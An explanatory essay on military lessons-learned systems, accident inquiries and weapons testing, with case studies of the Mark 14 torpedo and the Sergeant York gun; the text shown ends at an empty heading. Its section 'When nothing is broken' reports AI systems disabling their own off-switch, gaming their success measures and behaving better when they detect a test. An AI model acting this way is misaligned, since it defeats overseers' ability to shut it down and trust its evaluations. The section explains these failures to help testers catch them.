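# How armed forces respond to warnings about failures of autonomous systems

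## How armed forces collect lessons and test weapons

Armed forces have permanent institutions that find out why equipment, training or plans failed and work to prevent a repeat. Lessons-learned centres collect observations from operations and exercises, analyse them and pass them on. Accident investigators examine particular crashes or deaths. Test organisations try out weapons before troops depend on them. These institutions developed to deal with machines whose parts break and people who make mistakes. They now also have to deal with autonomous systems, which, once activated, select and carry out actions without a further human command. AI researchers have warned of an unfamiliar kind of failure, in which an AI system can work perfectly and still pursue something its makers did not intend.

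What an armed force would do with such a warning depends a good deal on how it handles ordinary ones. Military writers distinguish between a lesson identified and a lesson learned. A lesson identified is a problem that somebody has recorded and analysed, with a proposed remedy, but that nobody has yet fixed. It becomes a lesson learned when somebody has carried out the remedy and shown that it works. Getting from the first to the second is the hard part. NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC), an office in Portugal that runs the alliance's lessons database, made that step one of two questions for its 2010 conference. The two appeared at the time to be the "major stumbling blocks" in NATO's procedure, according to the conference summary in JALLC's web guide, *Lessons Learned*.

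### One fault report from start to finish

JALLC's *The NATO Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) gives the fullest public account of the procedure. In a hypothetical example, an army that follows it has bought a fleet of driverless supply trucks. The contract requires a truck to halt if it loses its radio link to the operator. During an exercise, one truck loses the link in a narrow valley but keeps driving. It crosses a track where a platoon is resting, without hitting anyone, and stops only when a sergeant reaches the emergency switch.

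Under the NATO procedure, someone should now write an observation, as they should whenever what happened differs from what people expected. This is a short account under four headings (observation, discussion, conclusion, recommendation) that goes into the alliance's database. The sergeant or the truck's operator is most likely to write it, since the people a problem affects are often the only ones who know about it. They may not bother, because the exercise has six days left, the truck worked again after a restart, and many staff, JALLC complains, seem to think that dedicated lessons officers relieve them of the job. If nobody writes the observation, there is no record of the problem, so nobody can count how often this happens.

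If the sergeant files an observation, a local manager at the headquarters approves or rejects it. Rejected observations go into an archive that ordinary users can open only with help from JALLC's database managers. An officer investigating a second runaway truck a year later would therefore need to know about the first incident already to ask for the rejected report.

An approved observation goes to analysis. A lessons staff officer, with help from specialists, has to establish the root cause, propose a remedy and name the tasking authority, the body that can decide on the remedy and pay for it. One technique on JALLC's list is to ask "why" five times. The truck drove on because its software still registered a link. The software registered a link because it was picking up another truck's transmitter and counted any signal as a link. It counted any signal because the contract never defined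 "loss of link". Each answer points to a different office: the unit that parked two transmitters close together, the manufacturer that wrote the code, and the officials who wrote the requirement. An analyst who stops at the first answer will only recommend guidance on radio discipline. The headquarters may be unable to find the root cause on its own because the manufacturer holds the software logs. In that case, it has to request professional analysis through the chain of command.

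The leadership of the headquarters that raised the problem must then endorse the analysis before the truck's failure counts as a lesson identified. If the leaders refuse, they can send the analysis back for more work or reject it, in which case it is archived.

An endorsed lesson passes up the chain of command to the tasking authority, here the office that manages the truck contract. If that office approves the lesson, its leadership must commit resources and assign one or more "action bodies" to do the work. The office can instead "note" the lesson, which means acknowledging receipt, explaining the decision and archiving the file. Feasibility is likely to weigh heavily in the choice, so the office may note a correct lesson if, for example, the software change it calls for costs more than the year's maintenance budget. JALLC therefore advises analysts to discuss resources with the tasking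 authority before they finish. This is sensible, but it also lets the office that would have to pay for the change influence the analysts' recommendations early on.

If the office approves, the action body, probably the project's engineers and the manufacturer, draws up a plan with milestones and carries it out. The problems at this stage are too few staff, too little money, untrained people and roundabout business procedures. The remedy is then validated, which means checking that it has fixed the original problem. For the truck, that would mean going back to the valley, or one like it, with several transmitters running. The tasking authority decides how thorough the check should be, and JALLC suggests consulting an independent expert "when time allows".

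The official definitions do not always require a remedy to be tested before it counts as a lesson learned. The handbook defines a lesson learned as an improvement "confirmed by validation when necessary", while the glossary of JALLC's web guide requires only that the remedy be approved and implemented. Under the glossary's definition, the truck's fault becomes a lesson learned on the day the manufacturer installs new software, even if no one drives back into the valley to test the fix.

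Few armed forces publish figures on how many reports make it through the lessons process. Air Mobility Command, the US Air Force's transport arm, did so for Turbo Challenge, an exercise that US Transportation Command sponsored in March 2019. The lessons programme received about 280 observations. Validation, which in American usage means the initial screening, cut them to 90, and 10 to 12 strategic-level issues were still awaiting resolution when the command published its account. The drop does not prove that the process failed, because the figures do not show how many of the other observations were duplicates, trivial or easy to fix on the spot, and readers would soon have ignored an office that forwarded all 280. But the programme had chosen to work only on strategic and operational issues, so a problem with a single truck in one location would have struggled to qualify.

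### The centres and their powers

None of the main lessons-learned centres buys weapons or commands troops. They differ in how close they sit to somebody who does.

The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, was for four decades the best-known military lessons centre. According to its website, it collected, analysed, distributed and archived lessons, and passed new problems to an Army Lessons Learned Forum that looked for solutions. It placed analysts in corps headquarters and published many handbooks. Titles from 2025 and 2026 cover fibre-optic drones, airspace control for small drones, the handover between commanders and Israeli experience of fighting underground in Gaza. Most of this is advice for units. A company commander can use it to change how soldiers fly their drones, but has no say over how the manufacturer builds them.

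The Army has since closed the lessons centre as part of a larger reorganisation. It first shut its Training and Doctrine Command (the U.S. Army's *Turning the page* describes the farewell ceremony), and on 2 October 2025 it activated a Transformation and Training Command in Austin, Texas (Borgeson, 2025, *Transformation and Training Command activated*). On 30 June 2026 it closed the Mission Command Center of Excellence at Fort Leavenworth and moved its people mainly into a new Transformation Integration Directorate, a transfer that Stenson (2026) had announced in *Combined Arms Command to inactivate Mission Command Center of Excellence*. The lessons centre had also closed by the middle of July. *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate* (Woode, 2026) reports that many of the personnel and functions of both bodies moved into the directorate, so the work continues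 there under a different name and chief.

Paul Reese, the directorate's acting director, told Woode that the Army now has "the complete life cycle of observation, change and assessment under one organization". If that holds, lessons have a shorter path to somebody who can act on them, because the directorate works for a three-star general. But Reese listed the problems a three-star command can solve as doctrine (the written principles by which a force plans and fights), training, leader development and organisational design. Equipment is within the directorate's remit but not on that list, and separate acquisition offices buy the Army's weapons. The merger also means that the organisation that makes a change will judge whether it worked, whereas NATO's handbook favours using an outsider. Reese expects the full results to take a year or two. As an early sign of success, he proposed the speed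 at which the directorate recommends changes, which does not measure how many of them are carried out.

The US joint lessons programme exists because the services did not tell one another what had gone wrong. *Lessons about Lessons* (Thomas and Schultz, 2015) is a fairly candid history of the programme, written from inside the Joint Staff, which serves the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Congress's auditors criticised the US Department of Defense in 1979 and again in 1985 for failing to share lessons across the services. The Joint Chiefs then had no authority to direct action across service lines. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 gave the Chairman more power, and a joint centre and database followed. In 1995 the auditors found units repeating many of the same mistakes, including some that could lead to friendly fire. After the attacks of September 2001, the Secretary of Defense asked what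 US forces had learned from the preceding years of combating terrorism. The answer took about three months and proved inadequate.

In the run-up to the Iraq war of 2003, the joint centre consisted of one government civilian and ten contractors, so its parent command assembled a team of more than thirty officers to collect lessons in the theatre. The team got access to the headquarters running the war only after its sponsor assured the commander there that it would work solely for him. A general has good reason to be wary of observers who report to others. Thomas and Schultz think the arrangement helped the commander greatly, perhaps to the detriment of other commands that could have used the findings. Once the findings could be shared, senior officers on the Joint Staff set up a steering committee to review progress every quarter, because many of the problems were beyond any one commander's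 authority.

The programme's present database, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, became the Pentagon's official one in January 2008, when more than thirty rival systems were in use. By August, the services, all ten combatant commands and three support agencies had it, and about half of these organisations were actively using it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* lists five phases in the current procedure: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. The Chairman must by law set policy for gathering and distributing joint lessons, but the services still train their own people and buy most of their own equipment.

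JALLC's powers are no greater. It describes its mission as monitoring and supervising the lessons process in NATO's commands, sharing lessons and advising. Since 2019 it has also assessed thirteen NATO headquarters on a two-year cycle, although each assessment begins with a questionnaire that a lessons officer fills in about their own headquarters. Under the division of labour set out in JATEC's *Closing the Adaptation Loop* (2026), JALLC identifies where NATO must adapt, and the alliance's two strategic commands turn its findings into recommendations and tasks. (JATEC is a newer NATO centre that brings Ukrainian experience into the alliance's analysis and training.) The strategic commands' power is also limited, since most of the aircraft, ships and trucks belong to member states. When NATO's deputy secretary general visited JALLC in January 2026 and remarked on the demand for faster analysis,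 the centre's commander pointed to a new series of "Rapid Response" reports (JALLC, 2026).

Britain divides the work of collecting lessons between the individual services and a joint staff. The political scientist Tom Dyson interviewed lessons personnel in both, and in Germany, in 2016 and 2017 for *The Military as a Learning Organisation* (2019). The British Army's lessons team was then based at the Land Warfare Development Centre in Warminster, and its joint counterpart at Joint Forces Command in Northwood. Dyson accepts that the division is unavoidable, because the services would treat a single joint office as an outsider. The danger is that a problem goes to a headquarters that lacks both the expertise and the money to solve it, and that ministers then cannot tell whom to hold to account. Joint Forces Command has since become Strategic Command, in 2019, and then Cyber and Specialist Operations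 Command, in 2025. Since 2025, a new National Armaments Director has overseen procurement (deciding what equipment to buy, setting its requirements, and contracting and paying for it). Lessons officers in Warminster can send findings to the Director's organisation but have no authority over it.

### Accident inquiries and weapons tests

Lessons-learned systems, accident inquiries and weapons tests are separate channels, and a warning that enters one does not automatically reach the others. People also use "lessons learned" loosely for anything a force finds out from failure.

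An accident inquiry examines a single event, usually one that caused harm. Its size depends on the deaths, injuries and cost of the damage, so a failure that harms nobody might get no inquiry. There are two kinds of investigation because their purposes conflict. A safety investigation aims to prevent the next accident and needs witnesses who will admit their own errors. A legal or administrative investigation establishes facts for discipline, compensation and the public record, which gives witnesses reason to be careful. After a serious crash, the US Air Force commonly convenes both a safety board, which can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate accident board, which prepares a report for release. In Britain, the head of the Defence Safety Authority can convene a service inquiry, a panel that establishes causes and makes recommendations without assigning blame. Investigators of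 either kind can explain an accident far more thoroughly than a lessons officer with a template, but others decide whether to act on their recommendations. Confidentiality helps witnesses speak candidly, but it can also keep the most useful parts of a safety report from the people who write requirements for the next machine.

Testing is meant to find faults before they cause harm. The developer and the programme office usually carry out developmental testing during design, to see whether a system meets its specification. For the truck, a technician on a flat test track switches off the transmitter, and the truck passes because it halts. In operational testing, ordinary military users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works in combat. A transport company that drove the trucks through hill country for a fortnight, with a dozen transmitters running, might well find the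 fault, but it could miss it if the hills it chose didn't trigger the fault.

In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing for the Pentagon and reports to Congress, which created the office in 1983. The defence secretary cut it back sharply in 2025. US law bars a major programme from full-rate production until the office has reported, but the report need not be favourable. Pentagon leaders may still buy a weapon that the office finds unsuitable for combat, and they can have good reasons, such as a war in progress or a worse alternative.

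The three channels also cover different stages of a machine's use. Testers examine it before troops receive it, lessons officers study it in use, and investigators examine it after something has gone wrong. They need to share their findings with each other and, above all, with the buyers. That link is weak for AI, since congressional auditors have found that the Pentagon does not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases.

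### What makes military learning work or fail

Scholars of military learning have borrowed much of their vocabulary from business schools. Their central term is absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and use it. The management researchers Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided this ability into potential and realised capacity, and Dyson applies the division to armies. An army that collects, stores and distributes information well has the potential to learn, but a large and well-kept database is little evidence that it has learned. The army realises its potential only through "knowledge transformation", which means combining new knowledge with what the organisation already believes, so that practice changes.

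Dyson criticised the 2016 edition of NATO's handbook for concentrating on technical guidance and neglecting this second half, and hoped the next edition would do better. The 2022 edition names mindset and leadership as the foundations of the whole system, but its detailed guidance still mostly covers steps, templates and database entries.

Soldiers pass on much of what they learn to friends, to the unit that relieves them, or in group messages, and it never enters a database. The truck crews would probably know within a week to park their transmitters apart. This informal learning is fast and close to the problem, but it tends to produce short-term fixes and is lost when people leave. Scholars describe an "adaptation trap", in which individuals and units adapt but the institution that trains and equips them does not, so the next brigade gets the same trucks and the same manual. A local workaround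 can even hide the need for a proper repair, because crews complain less about a fault they have learned to manage.

Researchers disagree about whether formal systems can close that gap. Theo Farrell, who studied the British in Afghanistan, argued that lessons-learned systems merely reinforce existing routines, and Adam Grissom thought they could help only with gathering information. Dyson counters with Raphael Marcus's research on the Israeli forces, which found that improvisation in the field led smoothly to changes in doctrine and training, and with James Russell's research on American units in Iraq. Both are valid counterexamples, but they come from forces in combat, where an enemy exploits slowness within weeks. They are weaker evidence about a weapon bought in peacetime and not yet used in combat.

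The way military careers work makes it harder to act on lessons. Senior officers have usually risen by mastering the methods and equipment that a new lesson calls into question. Dyson draws on the organisational theorist Chris Argyris, who observed that successful people have little practice at failing, become defensive and blame others when things go wrong. Junior officers risk embarrassment if they report a failure, and may gain influence by keeping useful knowledge to themselves. Dyson recommends that promotion boards reward experiment and candour, that senior leaders be held to account when they refuse to deal with an identified lesson, and that people be given time to think between tours. Military staff on a review team also typically move every two or three years, so the officer who opens an action plan may well be gone before anyone validates the remedy.

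Dyson's account is most concrete about committees. A review team of experienced officers, some fresh from operations, should examine observations and decide which office should deal with each. It should include reservists or civilians in permanent posts, who build up expertise and are less attached to any regiment's habits. A second, "cross-functional" team brings together the leaders of the main areas of military activity. It formally assigns the remedy, demands progress reports and oversees validation. To have any effect, this team needs control over scarce resources, a central place in the flow of information and formal rank in the hierarchy. A British officer at Warminster told Dyson that such a structure, at its best, can make a problem "severe", "immediate" and "personal" for the people who could solve it, so that inaction puts somebody's professional reputation at stake. The official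 who manages a truck's contract would not otherwise see a problem that way, even if the truck nearly ran over a platoon last spring.

Dyson presents this as an ideal type, a model of how learning would work if everyone acted rationally to achieve it. He based it on management research, military case studies and his interviews, and did not compare forces that had such committees with forces that lacked them. The model is best read as a list of places to look when a warning has failed. Dyson also observes that lessons offices and doctrine centres tend to be cut disproportionately when budgets shrink, which is timely given the Army's reorganisation.

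### When nothing is broken

Collecting lessons and testing weapons both depend on people recognising a failure when it happens. AI researchers have described several kinds of failure that are hard to recognise. One is goal misbehaviour, which many of them call misalignment, where an AI system competently pursues something other than what its designers or operators intended. Suppose a system is tasked with keeping a radar network running. Operators sometimes switch the system off for maintenance, which interrupts the radar, so it disables the switch. Testers usually find a broken part by looking for the drop in performance it causes, but here the radar has become more reliable. Every component also meets its specification, so an engineer who inspected the system part by part would not find the problem.

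Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated measure of success without doing the intended task. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which attempt looked better. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the people judging the clips approved. A test that uses the same camera will miss the fault too, and repeating it a thousand times will only make people more confident in the results. To find the fault, testers need to measure success in a second way that was not used in training, such as a view from the side.

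In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions. This can happen even when the measure of success is sound. In a demonstration published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran skilfully past the obstacles to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. No test on the original levels could have told the two goals apart, because both called for the same moves. Unlike an engineer checking a bearing for wear, who knows what wear looks like, a tester has to guess which wrong goal the system might have learned and then build a situation in which it would show.

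Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can make its test behaviour a poor guide to its behaviour in use. For example, a language model given control of an invented company's email, with a scandal planted in the messages, may write in its reasoning that the set-up looks like a test and then behave better than it would in a real office. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected official emissions tests and cut emissions while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model can acquire the ability in training without anyone asking for it, and developers reported cases of this in 2025 and 2026. Longer testing reveals more about a bearing, because a cracked one fails on the test stand as it does on the road, but it may reveal nothing more about a model that can recognise the tests.

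Each of these problems also disrupts the lessons process. An observation begins when someone notices that a result differs from what they expected, but a system that games its measure of success produces the expected figures. Analysts then have to identify a root cause, but engineers cannot point to a line of code that contains a trained network's goals. The usual remedy is more training, followed by a repeat of the test. A system that has learned to pass the test, or to recognise it, will pass again, and the problem will be recorded as a lesson learned.

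### Four questions for any warning

One can compare cases as different as a torpedo in 1941 and a language model in 2026 by asking the same questions about each.

- Who warned? The user in the field, the tester, the manufacturer's own engineer and the outside scientist differ in what they can see and in how readily a headquarters believes them.
- Who confirmed it? A commander can wave away one crew's complaint. A trial that reproduces the fault is harder to dismiss, and it matters who was willing to pay for the trial and how long they took to agree to it.
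- Who had the power to act? That means the authority to alter a design, a contract, a manual or an order, together with the money to do so. Often it belongs to somebody who neither saw the failure nor suffers from it.
- What changed, and how fast? A warning notice to crews can go out in a day, while a new requirement for the next generation of equipment can take ten years. The date that counts is the one on which somebody showed that the remedy worked.

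## The American torpedo failures of 1941 to 1943

American submarines entered the Second World War with a new torpedo, the Mark 14, that had three separate faults. It ran too deep, it often exploded too early, and when it struck a ship squarely it often failed to explode at all. In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon made 45 attacks, fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships. Submarine captains were already complaining, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the design, mostly blamed them. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, counts 21 months of war before the Navy had found and fixed all three faults.

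### How the torpedo worked

Nobody could control the Mark 14 once it had left its tube. It burned alcohol in compressed air and turned water into steam in the flame, and the steam drove turbines that turned the propellers. A gyroscope kept it on course. A pendulum, which responded to the torpedo's tilt, and a hydrostat, which measured water pressure, together worked the horizontal rudders to hold its depth. A captain could choose 46 knots for up to 4,500 yards or 31.5 knots for up to 9,000 yards, according to ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, an online copy of a chapter from the Bureau's official war history.

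A 91-pound mechanism called the Mark 6 exploder set off the warhead. Water flowing past the torpedo spun a small turbine, which pushed the detonator into place over the first 450 yards so that the torpedo could not explode beside its own submarine. After that, either a collision or a nearby steel hull could release a spring-driven firing pin. A collision knocked a weight loose inside the exploder, while an approaching hull distorted the earth's magnetic field and so produced a voltage in a coil. The Bureau valued the magnetic method because navies had begun to protect the sides of their large warships against torpedoes, while the bottoms remained vulnerable. The method also offered a chance of turning some near misses into hits.

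### Testing without live warheads

In 1926, the Bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, tested the magnetic exploder by firing two torpedoes with live warheads at an old submarine. According to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, one passed underneath without exploding and the other sank the target. The official history describes only the success. The Navy did not fire another live torpedo with the magnetic exploder at a target until the war.

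Newport tested its torpedoes with water-filled exercise heads instead of live warheads, mainly to save money. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to F. J. Milford's torpedo history for the Naval Submarine League. The Naval Undersea Museum adds that the Navy feared using up its small stock. The Destroyer History Foundation explains that the head expelled its water at the end of a run, so the torpedo floated and a boat could collect it. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either, and nobody measured how far below the ship they ran.

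Secrecy also removed a possible check on the magnetic exploder. The Bureau hid it from the fleet, issued a dummy version without the magnetic part, and began training selected officers on the real one only in the summer of 1941. Britain, Germany and Italy had their own magnetic exploders before the war.

There were nevertheless two warnings before the war. In 1938 a destroyer command in California found that half its practice torpedoes had malfunctioned, and that many had come up from 90 feet of water with mud on their noses. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance and rough handling. In 1939 Newport itself reported that exploders were going off early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes within about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploders properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

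### Running too deep

Newport's own tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet deeper than its setting, but nobody told the submarine commands. In late January 1942, after many complaints, the Bureau sent a torpedo expert to Pearl Harbor. A staff officer who prepared a torpedo with him recalled catching him with the gyroscope turned backwards, which would have sent the weapon off course. In his report, the expert blamed the crews. Further tests at Newport confirmed the four-foot error, and the Bureau notified the whole submarine force on 29 April. According to HistoryNet, the Bureau reasoned that four feet would make little difference against a large warship, so the crews must be missing through inexperience.

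Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Western Australia, decided to measure how deep the torpedoes ran. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, his staff hung a fishing net across Frenchman's Bay at Albany, and the submarine *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes through it on 20 and 21 June 1942. HistoryNet reports that the range was about 900 yards and that the exercise heads were filled with calcium chloride solution to match the weight of a live warhead. *Hit Or Miss*, in Invention & Technology, reports that two torpedoes set for 10 feet cut the net at 25 and 18 feet, and one set for zero cut it at 11. They ran 15, 8 and 11 feet too deep, an average of just over 11. Three shots are a small sample and the errors varied widely, but even the smallest was twice what Newport had admitted.

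The Bureau objected that Lockwood's men had balanced the torpedoes wrongly. The objection was fair, because weight does affect depth. Lockwood repeated the trial with changes to address it and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then ordered the Bureau to run its own tests. On 1 August 1942 the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran an average of 10 feet too deep. Captains could compensate at once by setting their torpedoes shallower.

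Newport had missed the error because the instrument that recorded depth on test runs had the same fault as the torpedo. Water flowing past a moving torpedo changes the pressure on its skin. Newport had moved the depth gear towards the tail, where this pressure was lower than in still water at the same depth, so the gear steered the torpedo down until the reading matched the setting. The recorder sat in the exercise head, where the pressure was low by almost the same amount, so it showed roughly the set depth even when the torpedo ran deeper. Testing the recorder in still water would not have exposed the problem, since the error appeared only in motion and grew with the square of the speed. Wartime warheads, by then heavier than the exercise heads, pulled the torpedo down further. Newport had also occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, but when the nets and the recorder disagreed, it discounted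 the nets, which hung crookedly in the slightest current.

### The magnetic exploder

Deep running had concealed the second fault, which was that the magnetic exploder could go off too early. A torpedo 20 feet below a keel was often too far from the ship for the exploder to go off at all. Once captains set their torpedoes to run shallower, some exploded as they entered a ship's magnetic field, up to 50 feet short of the hull. Crews thought this happened to about 10 percent of their shots, while the Bureau's analysis of combat reports put the figure at no more than 2 percent. Both figures are uncertain because an early explosion looks much like a hit through a periscope.

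Regional differences in the earth's magnetic field made the problem worse. The coil responded to changes in the horizontal part of the field. According to Milford's Naval Submarine League history, this works best where the field points steeply into the ground, as it does at Newport. Near the magnetic equator the field lies almost flat. The Bureau had tuned its exploder at one magnetic latitude, but submarines fought largely at others.

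Tyrell Jacobs of USS *Sargo* was the first captain to act. On his first patrol, in December 1941, he ordered his crew to switch off the magnetic feature, and he got into considerable trouble for it. Others asked permission to do so and did not get it. On 9 April 1943 USS *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. According to *H-008-3*, a paper by the director of the Navy's history office (Cox, 2017), seven would have hit but exploded early, and only one carrier was damaged, and only lightly. The Bureau meanwhile looked for faulty parts, ordered a redesign and suggested a longer arming distance, which the Pacific commands rejected.

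Lockwood had by then taken over the submarines at Pearl Harbor. He brought Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, his captains' reports and decoded Japanese radio messages that mentioned torpedoes exploding early. The messages were valuable evidence because the Japanese had no reason to make excuses for American captains. On 24 June 1943, Nimitz ordered the magnetic feature switched off. (The official history says 24 July, but Cox and Milford agree on June.)

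Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, Lockwood's successor in Australia, refused to join in switching off the exploder. He had run the secret project to develop it as a young officer, and he feared that if everyone switched it off, the Navy would never return to the idea. He gave way in December 1943 according to Milford, or by the spring of 1944 according to the official history. "We are licked," he wrote in his diary. The Bureau had improved versions ready by the autumn of 1943, but submariners no longer trusted the exploder.

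### The contact exploder

With the magnetic feature off, a torpedo had to hit a ship to explode, and this exposed the third fault. Crews had reported duds almost from the start of the war. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tunny I (SS-282)*, *Tunny*'s men saw a torpedo hit a tanker in early 1943 and throw up a small column of water without exploding, and sailors on the tanker ran to the spot.

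USS *Tinosa*'s attack on the 19,000-ton tanker *Tonan Maru No. 3* on 24 July 1943 was close to a controlled experiment. Her captain, Dan Daspit, stopped the tanker with his first six torpedoes, two of which exploded. He then fired nine more at the motionless ship, one at a time, from carefully chosen positions. All nine hit and none exploded. The Submarine Force Museum quotes his patrol report, which recorded repeated hits with "no apparent effect". The eleventh torpedo struck, turned and leapt clear of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," Daspit wrote. He kept his last torpedo and took it back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it.

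Lockwood's staff tested torpedoes against an underwater cliff off Kahoolawe, an uninhabited island near Maui. On 31 August a submarine fired three live torpedoes at the cliff, and two exploded. A diver put a line on the third, and the men who raised it and took it apart found bent guide pins inside the exploder. The staff also dropped warheads with dummy loads onto steel plates. The official history gives the height of the drop as 900 feet, almost certainly a misprint for 90, since an object falling about 94 feet lands at 46 knots.

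The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a head-on collision, the sudden stop bent the pin's guides and jammed it, or made it miss the percussion cap. A glancing blow was gentler and often let the pin work, so the captains' best shots were the most likely to fail. The same contact mechanism had worked in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46.3 knots the forces were about 1.9 times as great because they rise with the square of speed. Frank Blazich, a curator at the National Museum of American History, describes a surviving fired exploder whose guide rods are visibly distorted, though nobody knows what happened to it.

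As a stopgap, captains aimed for oblique hits. Workshops at Pearl Harbor then made lighter firing-pin parts, and the Bureau, which had found the same fault by firing torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay, combined them with a stronger spring. The repair was in place by October 1943. Counting from the fleet's first complaints gives these delays:

| Fault | First complaint | Official acceptance | Remedy | Delay |
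|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running too deep | By January 1942 | 1 August 1942 | Shallower settings at once; repair kits in late 1942 | About 6 months to acceptance, 10 or 11 to the kits |
| Magnetic exploder | December 1941 | 24 June 1943 at Pearl Harbor; December 1943 in Australia | Switched off | 18 months; 24 in Australia |
| Contact exploder | About December 1941 | After the trial of 31 August 1943 | Lighter parts by October 1943 | About 21 months to acceptance, 22 to repair |

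Progress was quick once someone had run a controlled trial. The Bureau accepted the depth error 42 days after the first net firing, and the cliff firings came 38 days after *Tinosa*'s attack. The histories describe no comparable trial of the magnetic exploder in the Pacific, and Nimitz ended the argument over it with an order.

### Were the Bureau's doubts reasonable?

The Bureau had reasonable grounds to doubt individual reports. In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor submarine command counted only nine contact-exploder failures and over 600 hits among more than 1,800 torpedoes. Some captains reported hits with over 60 percent of their shots and others with under 10 percent, using the same equipment in the same waters. Two-fifths of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a target's speed or see what a torpedo had done. According to a study for the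 Naval Submarine League, patrol reports sometimes contradicted themselves, and many early ones did not name the type of torpedo.

Captains also overstated their successes, which made the torpedo look better than it was. For 1942 they claimed to have sunk 211 ships with 1,442 torpedoes, but the post-war count was 109, according to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*. That is about one ship for every thirteen torpedoes, rather than the one for every seven that captains reported. Cox says some captains who had secretly switched off the magnetic feature also exaggerated the size of their targets to justify using more torpedoes on each. The ban on switching it off therefore helped distort the evidence that might have shown whether the ban was justified.

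The shortage of torpedoes was a weaker excuse. Lockwood's net trial needed only three, fitted with exercise heads, and by then submarines had fired more than 800 in combat, about a year's production, with little success. *Tinosa*'s nine duds alone cost about $90,000 at the pre-war price, three times as much as the torpedoes fired at the cliff. Secrecy was an even weaker excuse, because it had kept crews from learning to maintain the exploder, and the Bureau then blamed the exploder's failures on maintenance. The Bureau also already had evidence from the mud of 1938, the physicist's report of 1939 and Newport's tests of October 1941. In January 1942 it announced that the much older Mark 10 torpedo, in service for more than 25 years, ran four feet too deep. After that, the Bureau had no reasonable grounds for putting off a proper trial, even if it could still reasonably doubt a captain.

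The problem was that the Bureau judged complaints about its own work. Newport had held a monopoly on developing and making torpedoes since 1923, and it also tested them. The official history attributes the delay to misplaced confidence in past work and denies any petty attempt to cover up errors. That may well be true, but engineers relying on a faulty depth recorder could reject a correct complaint in good faith. *Tinosa*'s captain could save a torpedo as evidence but had no way to redesign it, and Lockwood needed King to make the Bureau test its own weapon.

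A Montana State University thesis, *Damn the torpedoes*, argues that almost two years of denial were inevitable. The German navy's torpedoes had nearly the same three faults, and its shore establishment responded similarly, which lends the argument some support. But the Bureau found the contact fault promptly once it fired torpedoes at steel plates, and it could have done that in 1938. Matthews thinks that independent operational testing would have caught all three faults before the war if the law had required it then. He is probably right about the depth error and the contact exploder, which tests with a net and a crane could reveal. But the magnetic exploder might have passed an independent test if the testers had also stayed near Newport.

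Rear Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, eventually conceded in a directive to Newport that the neglected work "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He also forbade the adoption of any torpedo device until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle. Ralph Enos, who managed the Navy's Mark 48 torpedo project in the 1970s, writes that the wartime failure led the Navy's later torpedo developers to go to "extraordinary lengths" in testing.

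## The Sergeant York gun and the Pentagon's independent test office

Forty years after the torpedo failures, the US Army began producing an anti-aircraft gun that nobody had tested in realistic combat conditions. The M247 Sergeant York was a tank chassis carrying radar, a computer and two 40-millimetre guns, and the Army planned to buy 614 of them for $4.04 billion. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, accepting the verdict of a small office that Congress had created two years earlier to evaluate weapons independently of the services that buy them. In 2025 another defence secretary removed most of that office's staff.

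### What the gun was meant to do

The Army wanted a new anti-aircraft gun to counter helicopters that made "pop-up" attacks, in which a pilot hovered behind a hill, climbed just high enough to fire an anti-tank missile and dropped back out of sight. By 1977 Soviet helicopters had a missile that reached 5 kilometres, while the Army's Vulcan gun reached only 1,200 metres, according to Russell Phillips' *An Ineffective System*. The new gun had to travel with the tanks, shoot much farther than the Vulcan and fire before the helicopter disappeared.

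The designers used automation to save time. One radar searched for aircraft, and the fire-control computer sorted its echoes into likely helicopters, likely aeroplanes and everything else. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent each aircraft a coded radio query and classed it as friendly if the reply was correct. The computer ranked the remaining targets, a second radar tracked the chosen one, and the computer aimed the guns at where it would be when the shells arrived. The gun was less autonomous than a torpedo because its crew of three still decided whether to fire, but they relied on the computer to identify the target.

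Hovering helicopters are hard for this kind of radar to detect because it separates moving objects from the landscape by the shift in frequency of their echoes. The body of a hovering helicopter produces almost no shift, but its rotor does. The gun's sensors therefore looked for spinning blades, according to *Shooting Down a Loser* in the Los Angeles Times. Other spinning objects nearby could mislead them.

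### Production before proof

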